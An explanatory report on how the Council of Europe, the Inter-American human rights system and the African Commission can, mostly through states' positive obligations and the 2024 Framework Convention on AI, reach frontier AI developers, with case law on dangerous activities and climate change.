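# Regional human rights bodies and the governance of advanced AI: the Council of Europe, the Inter-American system and the African Commission

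## The three regional systems and the home countries of AI developers

Regional human rights bodies are courts, commissions and organisations that supervise how states in one part of the world carry out their human rights duties. Three regions have a system of such bodies that includes a court: Europe through the Council of Europe, the Americas through the Organization of American States, and Africa through the African Union. Governments built these systems by treaty from the late 1940s onwards, mostly to address government misconduct such as torture, unfair trials, censorship and discrimination by officials.

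Over the past decade the same bodies have begun to deal with artificial intelligence. The treaties put duties on states, but frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are private firms, and most of them have their headquarters in the United States or China. A regional body can therefore compel such a company only through a government. How much it can achieve depends on fairly technical rules about who may complain, against which states, and what force the resulting decision has.

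### The Council of Europe

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, which has 27 members and its own AI law, the AI Act. All EU states belong to the Council of Europe, as do others such as Turkey, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The Council of Europe's decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers. Under the organisation's Statute, each member state has one vote on the Committee and is represented by its foreign minister or an alternate.

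The Council of Europe's central treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which its first members signed in 1950. It protects the rights to life, private life, free expression and freedom from discrimination, among others. The European Court of Human Rights, which has one judge for each state, applies the Convention. Under Article 34, any person, non-governmental organisation or group of individuals may apply to the Court as the victim of a violation by a state party. States may also complain about one another.

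The European Court of Human Rights' *Questions & Answers*, a guide for applicants from the Court's registry, lists the conditions for bringing a case. Applicants need not be citizens of the state they complain about, but they must have been within its jurisdiction, which usually means on its territory. They must first take the complaint through the national courts, usually up to the highest, and then have four months to apply to the Court. They must also have suffered the violation directly and personally, so they cannot challenge a law just because it seems unfair. The Court rejects the great majority of applications without notifying the government concerned.

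The victim requirement may be the most restrictive of these for AI. A person can meet it if a public agency denied them a benefit because of a biased model. But a person who fears that a future model will help a stranger build a weapon probably cannot, because nothing has happened to them yet.

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints only against states, not companies, although a company may itself apply as a victim. A developer that objects to a national AI regulation could therefore bring a case against the state in Strasbourg, but a user harmed by the developer could not bring one against the developer there.

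A judgment of the European Court of Human Rights binds the losing state, which must comply and pay any compensation the Court awards. The Committee of Ministers supervises compliance. If it considers that a state is refusing to comply, it can, by a two-thirds majority, ask the Court to rule on the refusal. The Court cannot annul a national law or overrule a national judge, so only the state's own institutions can change its law.

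Advisory opinions, statements of what the law requires without a dispute between parties, play a small part in Europe. The Committee of Ministers may request one under Article 47 of the Convention, but not on the content or scope of Convention rights, which excludes nearly every likely question about AI. Protocol No. 16, an optional addition to the Convention, is more useful. It allows the highest courts of states that have ratified it to ask the European Court of Human Rights questions of principle about how to interpret the Convention (European Court of Human Rights, 2026). The answers are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted in 2018, when France's ratification brought the protocol into force. A French supreme court hearing a dispute over an AI model could therefore ask for guidance before ruling.

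The Committee of Ministers also issues recommendations to governments, including one from 2020 on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems. According to the Council of Europe's *Information on Committee of Ministers' adopted texts*, recommendations do not bind member states, though the Committee may ask governments to report what they have done about them. A speaker at the Council of Europe's *Roundtable on Regulation in the 21st Century* put the total at close to a thousand recommendations in just over seventy years.

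### The Inter-American system

The Organization of American States (OAS) brings together the 35 independent countries of the Americas, including the United States and Canada. It has two human rights bodies. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, created in 1959, has seven independent experts and a secretariat in Washington. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, established in 1979, has seven judges and sits in San José, Costa Rica.

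Individuals cannot go straight to the Inter-American Court and must start with the Commission, whose rules on access are looser than those of the European Court of Human Rights. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Petition and Case System* (2010), any person, group or organisation may file a petition, for themselves or for someone else. Petitioners must normally exhaust the national courts and then file within six months. The Commission waives these requirements where national law offers no due process, where the state has blocked access to the courts, or where the courts delay without good reason. It finds states responsible for their acts, for their tacit consent to the acts of others, and for failing to act when they should have.

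The Organization of American States' *American Convention on Human Rights* (1969), the region's main treaty, sets out the steps that follow. The Commission asks the government for information, examines the facts and offers to broker a friendly settlement. If that fails, it writes a report with its conclusions and may add recommendations. The Commission or the state then has three months to take the case to the Court. If neither does, the Commission can adopt final conclusions, set the state a deadline and decide afterwards whether to publish.

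The Inter-American Court of Human Rights can decide cases only against states that have ratified the Convention and accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The Court's *Annual Report 2024* counts 20 such states among the 35 OAS members. Judgments against them are final and binding, and the Court can order a state to undo the consequences of a violation as well as pay compensation. The Court monitors compliance itself and reports states that fall short to the OAS General Assembly. A victim can also enforce the compensation part of a judgment through the state's own courts.

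Neither the United States nor Canada is among the 20. The United States signed the Convention in 1977 but never ratified it, and Canada has not joined it. According to the Organization of American States' *Cases and Petitions System* page, petitioners with claims against member states outside the Convention may rely on the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, a 1948 text that covers many of the same rights. The Commission examines petitions against the United States on that basis. Such a petition can lead at most to a friendly settlement or recommendations, because the Court cannot hear the case unless the state accepts its jurisdiction.

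Advisory opinions are much more widely available in the Inter-American system than in Europe's. Any OAS member state, and the organisation's main organs within their fields, may ask the Court to interpret the Convention or other human rights treaties that apply in the Americas. A state may also ask whether its own laws are compatible with those treaties. The system has no equivalent of the European ban on questions about the content of rights, so a government could request a general statement of what states owe their people when private companies deploy powerful AI. The opinion would not bind in the way a judgment does, but courts in the region often give such opinions weight.

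### The African system

The African Union has 55 member states, and all of them except Morocco have ratified the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which African leaders adopted in 1981. The Charter protects peoples as well as individuals, and includes collective rights such as those to development and to a satisfactory environment. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, a body of eleven experts based in Banjul, The Gambia, has supervised the Charter since 1987.

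A complaint to the African Commission is called a communication. Access is wider than in Strasbourg because the person or organisation that files it need not be the victim. Here too, complainants must first exhaust national remedies, unless these are unduly slow, and the respondent must be a state that has ratified the Charter. The Commission decides communications by issuing findings and recommendations, which are not formally binding, and neither are its resolutions and guidelines. The Charter also gives heads of state some control over publicity, since the Commission may publish its activity report only after their Assembly has considered it.

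The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, in Arusha, Tanzania, can issue binding judgments. It was created by a 1998 protocol that took effect in 2004 and that just over thirty states have ratified. The Commission, the states involved and African intergovernmental organisations may bring cases. Individuals and non-governmental organisations may go to the Court directly only if the state they accuse has made a declaration allowing it. Few states have made one, and several, including Rwanda, Tanzania, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire, later withdrew theirs. The Court also gives non-binding advisory opinions to the African Union, its member states and organs, and African organisations that the Union recognises.

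African governments have drafted one exception to the rule that only states answer to these courts. The Malabo Protocol of 2014 would give a future African court criminal jurisdiction over companies. It needs fifteen ratifications and has not entered into force. The crimes it lists, which include genocide, corruption and toxic waste offences, do not obviously cover most of the harms people fear from AI.

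### How a complaint about a company becomes a complaint about a state

A case can still centre on a private company, because states have a positive obligation to protect people's rights, including against harm by private companies. Agustina Del Campo, who directs a research centre on freedom of expression in Buenos Aires, explains this obligation for the Americas in *Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2025). Del Campo distinguishes a state's duty to respect rights by not interfering with them from its duty to guarantee them, which can require it to pass laws. The EFF, an American digital rights group, divides the Inter-American obligation into duties to prevent, investigate, punish and remedy violations. Its analysis concerns governments that use AI to make decisions about people. Extending these state duties to cover a company that trains a model and sells access to it goes beyond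 that analysis and is harder, since the state may know very little about what the company is doing.

Under the doctrine of horizontal effect, the European Convention on Human Rights can similarly apply to relations between private parties. *The European Court of Human Rights*, a guide by FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, explains that this usually happens through national judges. If they fail to protect one private party's rights against another, that failure is an omission by the state, and the losing party can take the case to the European Court in Strasbourg.

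Suppose a company in Paris trains a model on leaked hospital files, and the model reproduces a patient's diagnosis when strangers type in the patient's name. The patient complains to the French data protection authority, then sues, and loses at every level because French law has a gap. Within four months the patient applies to the European Court, arguing that France failed to protect private life under Article 8 of the Convention. If the patient wins, France owes compensation and has to deal with the gap. The company is not a party to the case, so the judgment affects it only when French law changes or a French regulator acts differently.

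States are usually held to a standard of due diligence, meaning the care a state or company must take to foresee, prevent and repair harm to rights. This standard does not require states to prevent every harm. In *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), its first judgment on the merits, the Inter-American Court held that a state can be responsible for a private person's act if it did not take due care to prevent or respond to it. What counts as due care for AI is open to argument, but a government that has never looked at what its developers are building is in a weaker position than one that looked and misjudged the risk.

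### What companies themselves are supposed to do

For companies, "due diligence" has a more specific meaning, which comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, endorsed by the UN Human Rights Council in 2011. The Principles rest on three ideas: states have a duty to protect people from abuses by business, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, and victims need access to a remedy. A company doing human rights due diligence assesses the harm its activities cause or could cause, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked, and reports on it publicly. For an AI developer, this would cover the data it trains on, the tests it runs before release and the customers it sells to. Since 2019, the UN human rights office has run B-Tech, a project on applying the Principles to technology companies.

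Del Campo observes that companies comply with the Principles voluntarily and to varying degrees, with no effective monitoring. She writes that these weaknesses led several states and international organisations to promote direct regulation, with laws that partly copy the Principles' language on identifying and reducing risks.

People take soft law seriously mainly because voluntary texts can become law. Soft law includes resolutions, guidelines and declarations that guide conduct but do not bind as treaties do. The Guiding Principles are soft law, as are the recommendations of the Committee of Ministers and the resolutions of the African Commission. A company can ignore such a text without legal consequence, but legislators can copy it and judges can draw on it when they interpret a binding treaty.

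### Where the developers are

Only states can be respondents before these bodies, so a developer's home country determines which of them, if any, can examine how the government there supervises the developer. The table lists the main frontier developers by headquarters location.

| Developer | Home state | Regional body that can hear a complaint against that state | Strongest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
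| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom (its parent, Alphabet, is in the United States) | European Court of Human Rights; for the United States, the Inter-American Commission | Binding judgment against the United Kingdom; recommendations to the United States |
| Mistral AI | France | European Court of Human Rights | Binding judgment |
| Cohere | Canada | Inter-American Commission, under the American Declaration | Recommendations |
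| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | United States | Inter-American Commission, under the American Declaration | Recommendations |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | China | None | None |

Only two of these companies have their headquarters in a country that a regional court can bind, and one of them has an American parent company. None is based in an African state or in a state under the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction. China belongs to none of the three organisations, so a person harmed by a Chinese developer has no regional body to complain to about the Chinese government's supervision of that developer.

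A country where people use an AI model can also be a respondent, even if the developer is based elsewhere. American and Chinese models have users in Brazil, Kenya and Germany, and those countries have positive obligations towards people on their territory. A Brazilian could argue that Brazil failed to protect them from an American chatbot, and the case could end in a binding judgment of the Inter-American Court. But Brazil can regulate how a company offers its product to Brazilians far more easily than how it trains the model in California. This is a serious limit for frontier AI, because companies make some of the most serious decisions, such as how much testing to do and how well to guard a model against theft, before any user sees it.

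People who agree on these legal facts hold four main views about what follows from them. Some think a binding AI treaty, above all the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention, can commit governments in and beyond Europe to controlling what developers do. Others put their hopes in the courts, which could use positive obligations to make states regulate developers, one case at a time. Advocates of soft law expect more from the standards, hearings and reports of the African and Inter-American bodies, which can influence national laws and company practice without being binding. Sceptics think the regional bodies are the wrong venues for frontier AI because they work too slowly and lack the money and political support to influence the companies or the two governments that matter most.

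## The view that a binding treaty can do it: the Council of Europe's AI convention

The Framework Convention is the Council of Europe's treaty on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, and governments began signing it in Vilnius that September. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. It is separate from the European Convention on Human Rights, so nobody can bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights for a breach of the Framework Convention alone.

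### The supporters' case

Supporters of a treaty argue that soft law is too weak. In 2020 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, warned that soft law and self-regulation had so far failed to protect human rights from the effects of AI. The warning appears in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (CAIDP, 2024), a collection of documents from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. The Assembly's legal affairs committee also strongly believed that legal regulation was necessary and welcomed the finished draft in April 2024, its Icelandic rapporteur Ævarsdóttir (2024) reported in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

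A treaty addresses that complaint because it is legally binding. A state that ratifies the Framework Convention owes its duties to the other parties under international law, and those duties bind later governments unless the state formally withdraws. Article 34 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) also prohibits reservations, which are declarations that exclude part of a treaty, except for one that lets federal states respect their internal division of powers.

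The treaty also covers the whole life of an AI system. The accompanying Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) gives examples of the stages, from planning, data collection and model building, through testing and release, to monitoring and retirement. For frontier AI, the stages before release are the important ones.

Perhaps the best argument for the treaty is its geographic reach. Most frontier developers are outside Europe, so a treaty among European states alone would miss them. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, eleven non-member states helped negotiate this one. Seven are in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay and Argentina), and the others are Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's Secretary General, called the result a global treaty "supported by states in different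 continents". Ratification would give the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, binding international duties on AI and human rights that no regional court can impose on it.

The European Parliament consented to the treaty on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. According to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the treaty sets a global baseline, while the AI Act and related laws set a higher standard inside the EU. The EU's supporters add that countries that would never copy the AI Act might accept a looser version of the same ideas. In Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, described the EU's motive more bluntly as an attempt to "internationalise the AI Act".

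Earlier Council of Europe treaties have spread beyond Europe. The organisation's 1981 data protection convention took four years to enter into force and now has more than fifty parties, including several in Africa and Latin America. Many non-European states have also joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. But no African state took part in negotiating the Framework Convention, and neither did China. States that were absent from the negotiations can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if the Committee of Ministers invites them and every existing party consents.

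### What the treaty requires

Most of the treaty's articles oblige each state to "adopt or maintain" measures of some kind. The word "maintain" lets a state comply through laws it already has. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says that guidance, circulars and other non-binding measures can count too. Article 1 adds that measures should vary with the severity and probability of the harm, so a state may leave a spelling checker alone and concentrate on software that screens asylum claims.

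Article 2, in words taken from the OECD, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A chatbot built on a large language model clearly qualifies. Article 3 requires states to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry. For all other private activity, states must "address risks and impacts", a looser duty that has caused most of the argument about the treaty.

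The convention places a general duty on states, in Article 4, to keep activities involving AI consistent with their human rights obligations. Article 5 adds a general duty to take measures against the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence and people's ability to form opinions freely. The drafters' stated aim was to make existing obligations effective where AI is involved, not to create new human rights.

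Articles 6 to 13 contain the principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. They are very short. Article 8 requires "adequate" transparency and oversight suited to the context, including ways to identify AI-generated content, and leaves everything else to the state. Article 12, on reliability, comes closest to what AI safety researchers work on. It mentions quality and security, and the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report adds robustness, accuracy and that systems should be "secure and safe by design". Article 13 encourages supervised test environments (regulatory sandboxes). None of these articles sets a technical standard or names a capability that would make a model too dangerous to release.

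The provisions on remedies are more concrete. Article 14 requires states to ensure that AI systems which could significantly affect human rights are documented, and that the bodies entitled to this information receive it. People affected by a decision must get enough information to contest it, and must be able to complain to a competent authority. If a bank refuses a woman a loan because of a model's score, she should therefore be able to learn enough about the score to challenge the refusal, at least if her country applies the article to banks.

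Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects someone's rights. States must also seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with a machine. The drafters suggest human review of decisions as one safeguard. They also suggest operational constraints built into a system that it cannot override, an idea unusually close to the concerns of AI safety research. But each state decides what counts as a "significant" effect, and so when Articles 14 and 15 apply.

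Article 16 would matter most for a frontier developer. It requires states to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessment has to continue throughout a system's life. The measures must include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also include consultation with people whose rights are at stake and require testing before first use and after significant changes. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says only that testing "may" include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. The Council of Europe has since published HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing these risks.

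The same article contains the treaty's strongest-sounding provision. Each state must assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures for "certain uses" of AI that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not have to adopt a ban. A government that studied live facial recognition in public places and chose to regulate it lightly would have complied. The provision also offers little to people who want governments to stop companies from training more powerful models, because it only concerns uses of AI.

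### How the parties would check on one another

Article 26 requires every state to have at least one body that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with the powers, expertise and resources to do so. This could be a data protection authority, or a unit inside a government department provided it is independent enough of those it oversees.

At the international level, Article 23 creates a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of representatives of the states that have joined. It can discuss problems, exchange information, hold public hearings and make recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. These recommendations are not binding, but states should take them into account in good faith. Article 24 requires each party to report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public authorities and private companies.

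If one state thinks another is breaking the treaty, the two must settle the dispute under Article 29 by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The treaty sets up no court or committee to which individuals can complain, and it provides for no inspections or fines. Its supervision is much weaker than that of the European Convention on Human Rights.

### Security, defence and unreleased models

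Three exemptions narrow the treaty's scope. One lets states choose not to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, whoever carries them out, so a company building a model for an intelligence agency can fall outside the treaty. Such activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The treaty still covers ordinary policing, and it covers "dual use" systems to the extent that they serve purposes other than national security. In September 2023 civil society groups urged negotiators to leave national security out of the text, or to mention it only as a ground for restrictions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate. Governments kept the exemption and created no international body that could check a state's claim to it.

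The treaty does not cover national defence. The drafters copied this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. Reiners gave the example of Israel, which has signed the treaty, and said the treaty would not affect its use of AI to select targets in Gaza.

For frontier AI, the research exemption may be more important than either. Under Article 3(3), the treaty does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing is done in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a company trains a model and tests it on its own isolated servers, the treaty does not require any government to look at that work. If the company instead lets the model operate on the open internet during a test, where it might reach other people's data, the treaty probably applies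 under the exception for risky testing.

The exemption partly just delays the treaty's requirements. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, once systems are released they should in principle comply with the treaty "in regard to their design and development" too. A regulator could then ask how the company had chosen its training data or tested the model. That helps with products that are biased or leak data, but much less with dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the model. The treaty is also unclear about whether a company that uses a powerful model only internally, for example to write its own software, has made it "available for use".

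### Two ways to deal with companies

Article 3(1)(b) lets each state choose how to address the risks from private companies that are not acting for a public authority. The state can apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI (Articles 4 to 22) to those companies, or it can take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the convention, and it may change the declaration later.

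The second option is very broad. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, states do not necessarily need new legislation and may use "administrative and voluntary measures". On that reading, a government could point to safety promises its leading AI companies had made to it. But the duty to address the risks is itself binding, and a state may not use the clause to cut back its other human rights obligations. The drafters also expected states that choose this option to develop their approach over time. The Explanatory Report states in its opening lines that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so a court or the Conference of the Parties could take a stricter view.

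The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in a government register of treaties, lists declarations by only three parties or signatories. In the simplest, Norway says it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. The EU chose the same option for private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, and will apply the chapters by implementing the AI Act. It adds that other EU laws may contribute.

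Ukraine declared in May 2025 that it would take "other appropriate measures" consistent with the treaty's purpose, but it did not name any. Article 3(1)(b) obliges a state to specify "how it intends to implement" the duty, and Ukraine's declaration largely repeats the article's wording. The EU's declaration instead cites a published law that can be compared with the treaty. A country at war may have good reasons to leave its options open. But if the other parties accept a declaration like this without asking for more, they will learn little from the declarations about how states plan to implement the duty.

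### How the clause came about

Early drafts treated companies quite differently. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reconstructs the drafting history from the published versions. A preparatory committee had recommended considering a framework convention, a treaty that sets broad principles and leaves states to work out the details. It reasoned that detailed duties might be premature, that states would join a looser treaty more readily, and that rigid rules might obstruct innovation. A second committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, then negotiated the text from 2022 to 2024.

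The convention's first draft, dated June 2022, applied to AI activities by both public and private actors. It defined an "AI provider", an "AI user" and an "AI subject", and gave the subject specific rights, including human review and access to relevant records. The draft of July 2023 dropped the three definitions, the direct regulation of companies and most of the specific rights. It still gave people a right to know that they were interacting with an AI system, but the final treaty replaced this with a duty on states to "seek to ensure" that people are told.

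It is hard to establish who wanted these changes. Civil society groups blamed the involvement of non-member states, above all the United States, for weaker safeguards and for their own exclusion from the drafting group in January 2023. In a joint statement, CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials objected to the exclusion, saying they had contributed to the work for more than two years. A year later, the news site Euractiv reported that the EU was preparing to resist a "carve-out" for the private sector. This suggests that the final clause was a compromise between governments that disagreed over whether companies should be fully covered.

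This cannot be confirmed from the official record. The negotiators settled the contentious points in closed sessions, and when Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat for the preparatory papers in 2025, it replied that they were not public. Stoyanova notes that such secrecy is normal for Council of Europe treaties and dates from a 1960s decision. It is still awkward for a treaty that promotes transparency, and it makes the vaguer clauses harder to interpret. In its May 2024 statement, the Council of Europe explained the two options by saying that legal systems differ around the world.

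### Signatures and ratifications

Signing a treaty signals an intention to join it, but the treaty binds a state only once the state has ratified it and it is in force. The Framework Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the first on 15 May 2026, when the EU ratified at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova. Albania's signature on 15 June brought the number of signatories to 21: fifteen member states, five other states and the EU. Only the EU had ratified by then, so the treaty was not in force.

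The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification would count towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. The three will therefore most likely come from member states outside the EU that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom.

Some websites give a different account. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) wrongly states that the date of entry into force is 1 November 2025 and that the United Kingdom, France and Norway are among the countries that have ratified. The Dutch Treaty Database shows no ratification by the United Kingdom or Norway, and France has not signed in its own right.

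The position of the governments that host the main frontier developers, according to the same register, is as follows.

| Home government | Frontier developers | Signed | Ratified | Declared approach to companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 5 September 2024 | No | None |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | 5 September 2024 | No | None |
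| France, through the EU | Mistral AI | 5 September 2024 | 15 May 2026 | Applies Chapters II to VI through the AI Act |
| Canada | Cohere | 11 February 2025 | No | None |
| China | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | No | No | None |

The United States signed under President Biden, and the register shows neither a ratification nor a renunciation since. Its signature obliges it at most to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. If a president submitted the treaty to the Senate, ratification would need a two-thirds majority. The United States could also use the exception for countries with federal systems. The federal government would then only have to inform the individual states of the treaty's provisions on matters that belong to them, and encourage them to act.

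Even with quick ratifications, the treaty would start slowly. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the treaty then enters into force on the first day of the following month. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, the treaty would take effect on 1 May 2027, and the first national reports would be due by May 2029. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so several generations could appear before any government had to explain to the others what it was doing about them.

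### An American developer selling in the EU

Suppose a company in San Francisco offers a new chatbot to customers in Germany. The AI Act already applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. The treaty adds no second set of duties. Stoyanova notes that the EU's 2024 decision to sign it provides for implementation exclusively through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. A customer in Berlin could not sue the company under the treaty.

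The effects on this company would be indirect. International agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and rank above ordinary EU legislation. Once the treaty is in force, EU judges would have a reason to interpret unclear parts of the AI Act in line with it. The treaty would also set a minimum that EU legislators could not go below if they cut back the AI Act. That minimum is low because the treaty leaves so much to each party's judgement, so legislators could probably weaken or delay many of the AI Act's detailed duties without breaching it.

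The treaty could change more for the same company in countries that have no general AI law, such as the United Kingdom. If the British government ratified it and chose to apply Chapters II to VI to companies, it would have to show how British law provides for risk assessment, documentation and complaints about private AI systems, and it might need new legislation. If it chose "other appropriate measures", it could try to rely on existing regulators and voluntary commitments, and the treaty might have no noticeable effect on the company.

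The treaty changes nothing in California, where the company trains its models, unless the United States ratifies it. Even then, the research exemption would cover much of the work before release, and the US government could choose the looser option for the rest. The EU's declaration does not cover a model that a company trains in America and never offers in Europe, because it concerns companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU.

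### How optional is the treaty?

Critics questioned from the start how binding the treaty would be. When the first governments signed, lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird pointed out that it has only a vague reporting mechanism and "no strict enforcement criteria", which could limit its effect. Reiners argued, in Computer Weekly's paraphrase, that the treaty is "not especially legally binding" because it is opt-in. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had already raised concerns in March 2024 about the draft's scope, its clarity and its lack of clear prohibitions.

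States choose whether to ratify any treaty. The more serious charge concerns what a state must do about companies after it ratifies. A government that already has laws on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination, and whose AI companies have signed a voluntary safety code, could probably ratify, declare these to be its "other appropriate measures", report on them every few years and change nothing. A government with no such laws would find this harder to defend, but only the representatives of other governments could object, and those governments may have made the same choice.

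Supporters answer partly that a treaty regulating companies directly might have lost the United States and others, and that a strict treaty without them would have reached few frontier developers. This argument would be more persuasive if the weaker rules on companies had led the United States to ratify the treaty, but so far it has only signed.

Stoyanova offers a better defence. The AI Act sorts AI systems into risk categories with fixed duties for each, but the treaty does not. Stoyanova argues that this makes the treaty's obligations more abstract but not necessarily weaker, because states must keep AI activities consistent with human rights law whatever a system's level of risk. On this view, Article 3(1)(b) places positive obligations on states to regulate companies, including duties to prevent harm. A state that relied on a voluntary code while people suffered serious and foreseeable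 harm could not claim to have taken "appropriate" measures.

That reading fits the text and gives "appropriate" some definite meaning, but the treaty gives nobody the power to enforce it. National judges might enforce it in countries where courts apply treaties directly, though most of the articles are too general to decide a case on. The preamble also allows for further instruments on specific issues, so states could one day add a protocol on frontier models, which would bind only the states that ratified it.

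The European Court of Human Rights is a more likely route. It cannot rule on breaches of the Framework Convention, but it regularly uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, and Stoyanova expects the AI principles to guide the development of human rights standards. A judge deciding whether a government had done enough to protect someone from a company's AI system could check the government's record against Article 16, including whether anyone had assessed the risks or required tests before release. The Court has been willing to use treaties this way even against states that never ratified them, as in the 2008 Turkish trade union case *Demir and Baykara*. The Framework Convention could therefore influence what the Court expects of governments that chose the looser option on companies, or that never joined.

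## The view that courts can make states regulate developers

No regional court needs a new treaty to hear a case about AI. Supporters of litigation argue that states already have a duty to regulate dangerous private activities, that regional bodies have held governments to it for decades, and that it covers AI developers just as it covers mines and waste dumps. Their argument has three premises:

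1. A state must protect the life and private life of people within its jurisdiction, including against private actors.

2. A state breaches this duty if it knew or should have known of a serious risk and failed to take reasonable measures against it, such as regulation.

3. Some AI systems pose serious risks of this kind, and governments know or should know about them.

If all three hold, a state that hosts a developer of dangerous AI, or allows its product onto the national market, could be responsible for the resulting harm even though no official built or used the system. Bodies in all three regions have accepted the duty and some version of the knowledge test. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI risks are definite enough to meet that test and who may bring a complaint about them.

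### Europe: from a rubbish tip to climate change

On 28 April 1993 methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Ümraniye, a district of Istanbul. The explosion set off a landslide that buried slum houses below the tip and killed 39 people, nine of them relatives of a resident named Maşallah Öneryıldız. Two years earlier an expert report had warned that the tip had no means of preventing such an explosion. Istanbul City Council tried to have the report set aside and opposed a recommendation from the Prime Minister's Environment Office to bring the site up to standard.

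In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life under Article 2 of the European Convention. The Court held that Article 2 applies to "any activity, whether public or not" that may endanger life. States must have regulations for dangerous activities that suit the activity and its level of risk. These regulations must cover "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" and require everyone involved to take practical precautions. States must also inform the public of the danger and have procedures for finding faults.

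The Court found that, given the report and Turkey's own safety rules, the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to people living near the tip. Turkey argued that clearing slums and moving waste sites were matters of social policy, on which an international court should not impose its own view. The judges partly agreed. States have a wide "margin of appreciation", the latitude that the Court leaves them in difficult social and technical matters, and it will not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. But the Court ruled against Turkey because a gas-extraction system would have been effective and affordable.

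*Asserting the right to life*, an academic article on the case, describes it as the first successful right-to-life claim about industry in Strasbourg. According to the article, the ruling rests on the idea that a state can be indirectly responsible for any activity within its jurisdiction because it has the power to regulate them all.

An AI case would differ from the Istanbul one, in which a public authority ran the tip and experts had identified the exact danger. Private ownership has turned out not to matter much. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on case-law of the Convention* (2025) includes asbestos at a private metal company among the dangerous activities, citing a 2025 judgment against Italy. Whether the authorities knew of a specific danger matters more. In *L.C.B. v. United Kingdom* (1998), a woman who had had leukaemia as a child argued that her father's exposure to British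 nuclear tests had caused it. She lost because the information available to the authorities at the time did not oblige them to warn her parents.

The Court faced the problem of harm with millions of causes in a case about climate change. An association of older Swiss women and four individual women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming, which makes deadly heatwaves more common. In its 2024 judgment the Grand Chamber, the Court's largest panel of judges, recognised a right to effective state protection from the serious adverse effects of climate change. It found that Switzerland had violated Article 8, on private and family life, mainly by failing to set adequate limits on its national emissions. The Court gave states less latitude over whether to aim for sufficient cuts than over how to achieve them.

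But the four women lost their own claims. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) sets an "especially high threshold" for an individual to count as a victim of climate change. Applicants must show that it exposes them to intense harm and that they have a pressing need for individual protection. The judges wanted to keep out complaints made on behalf of the general public. They let the association proceed because it was dedicated to the issue and represented affected people, but they based this exception on the special features of climate change.

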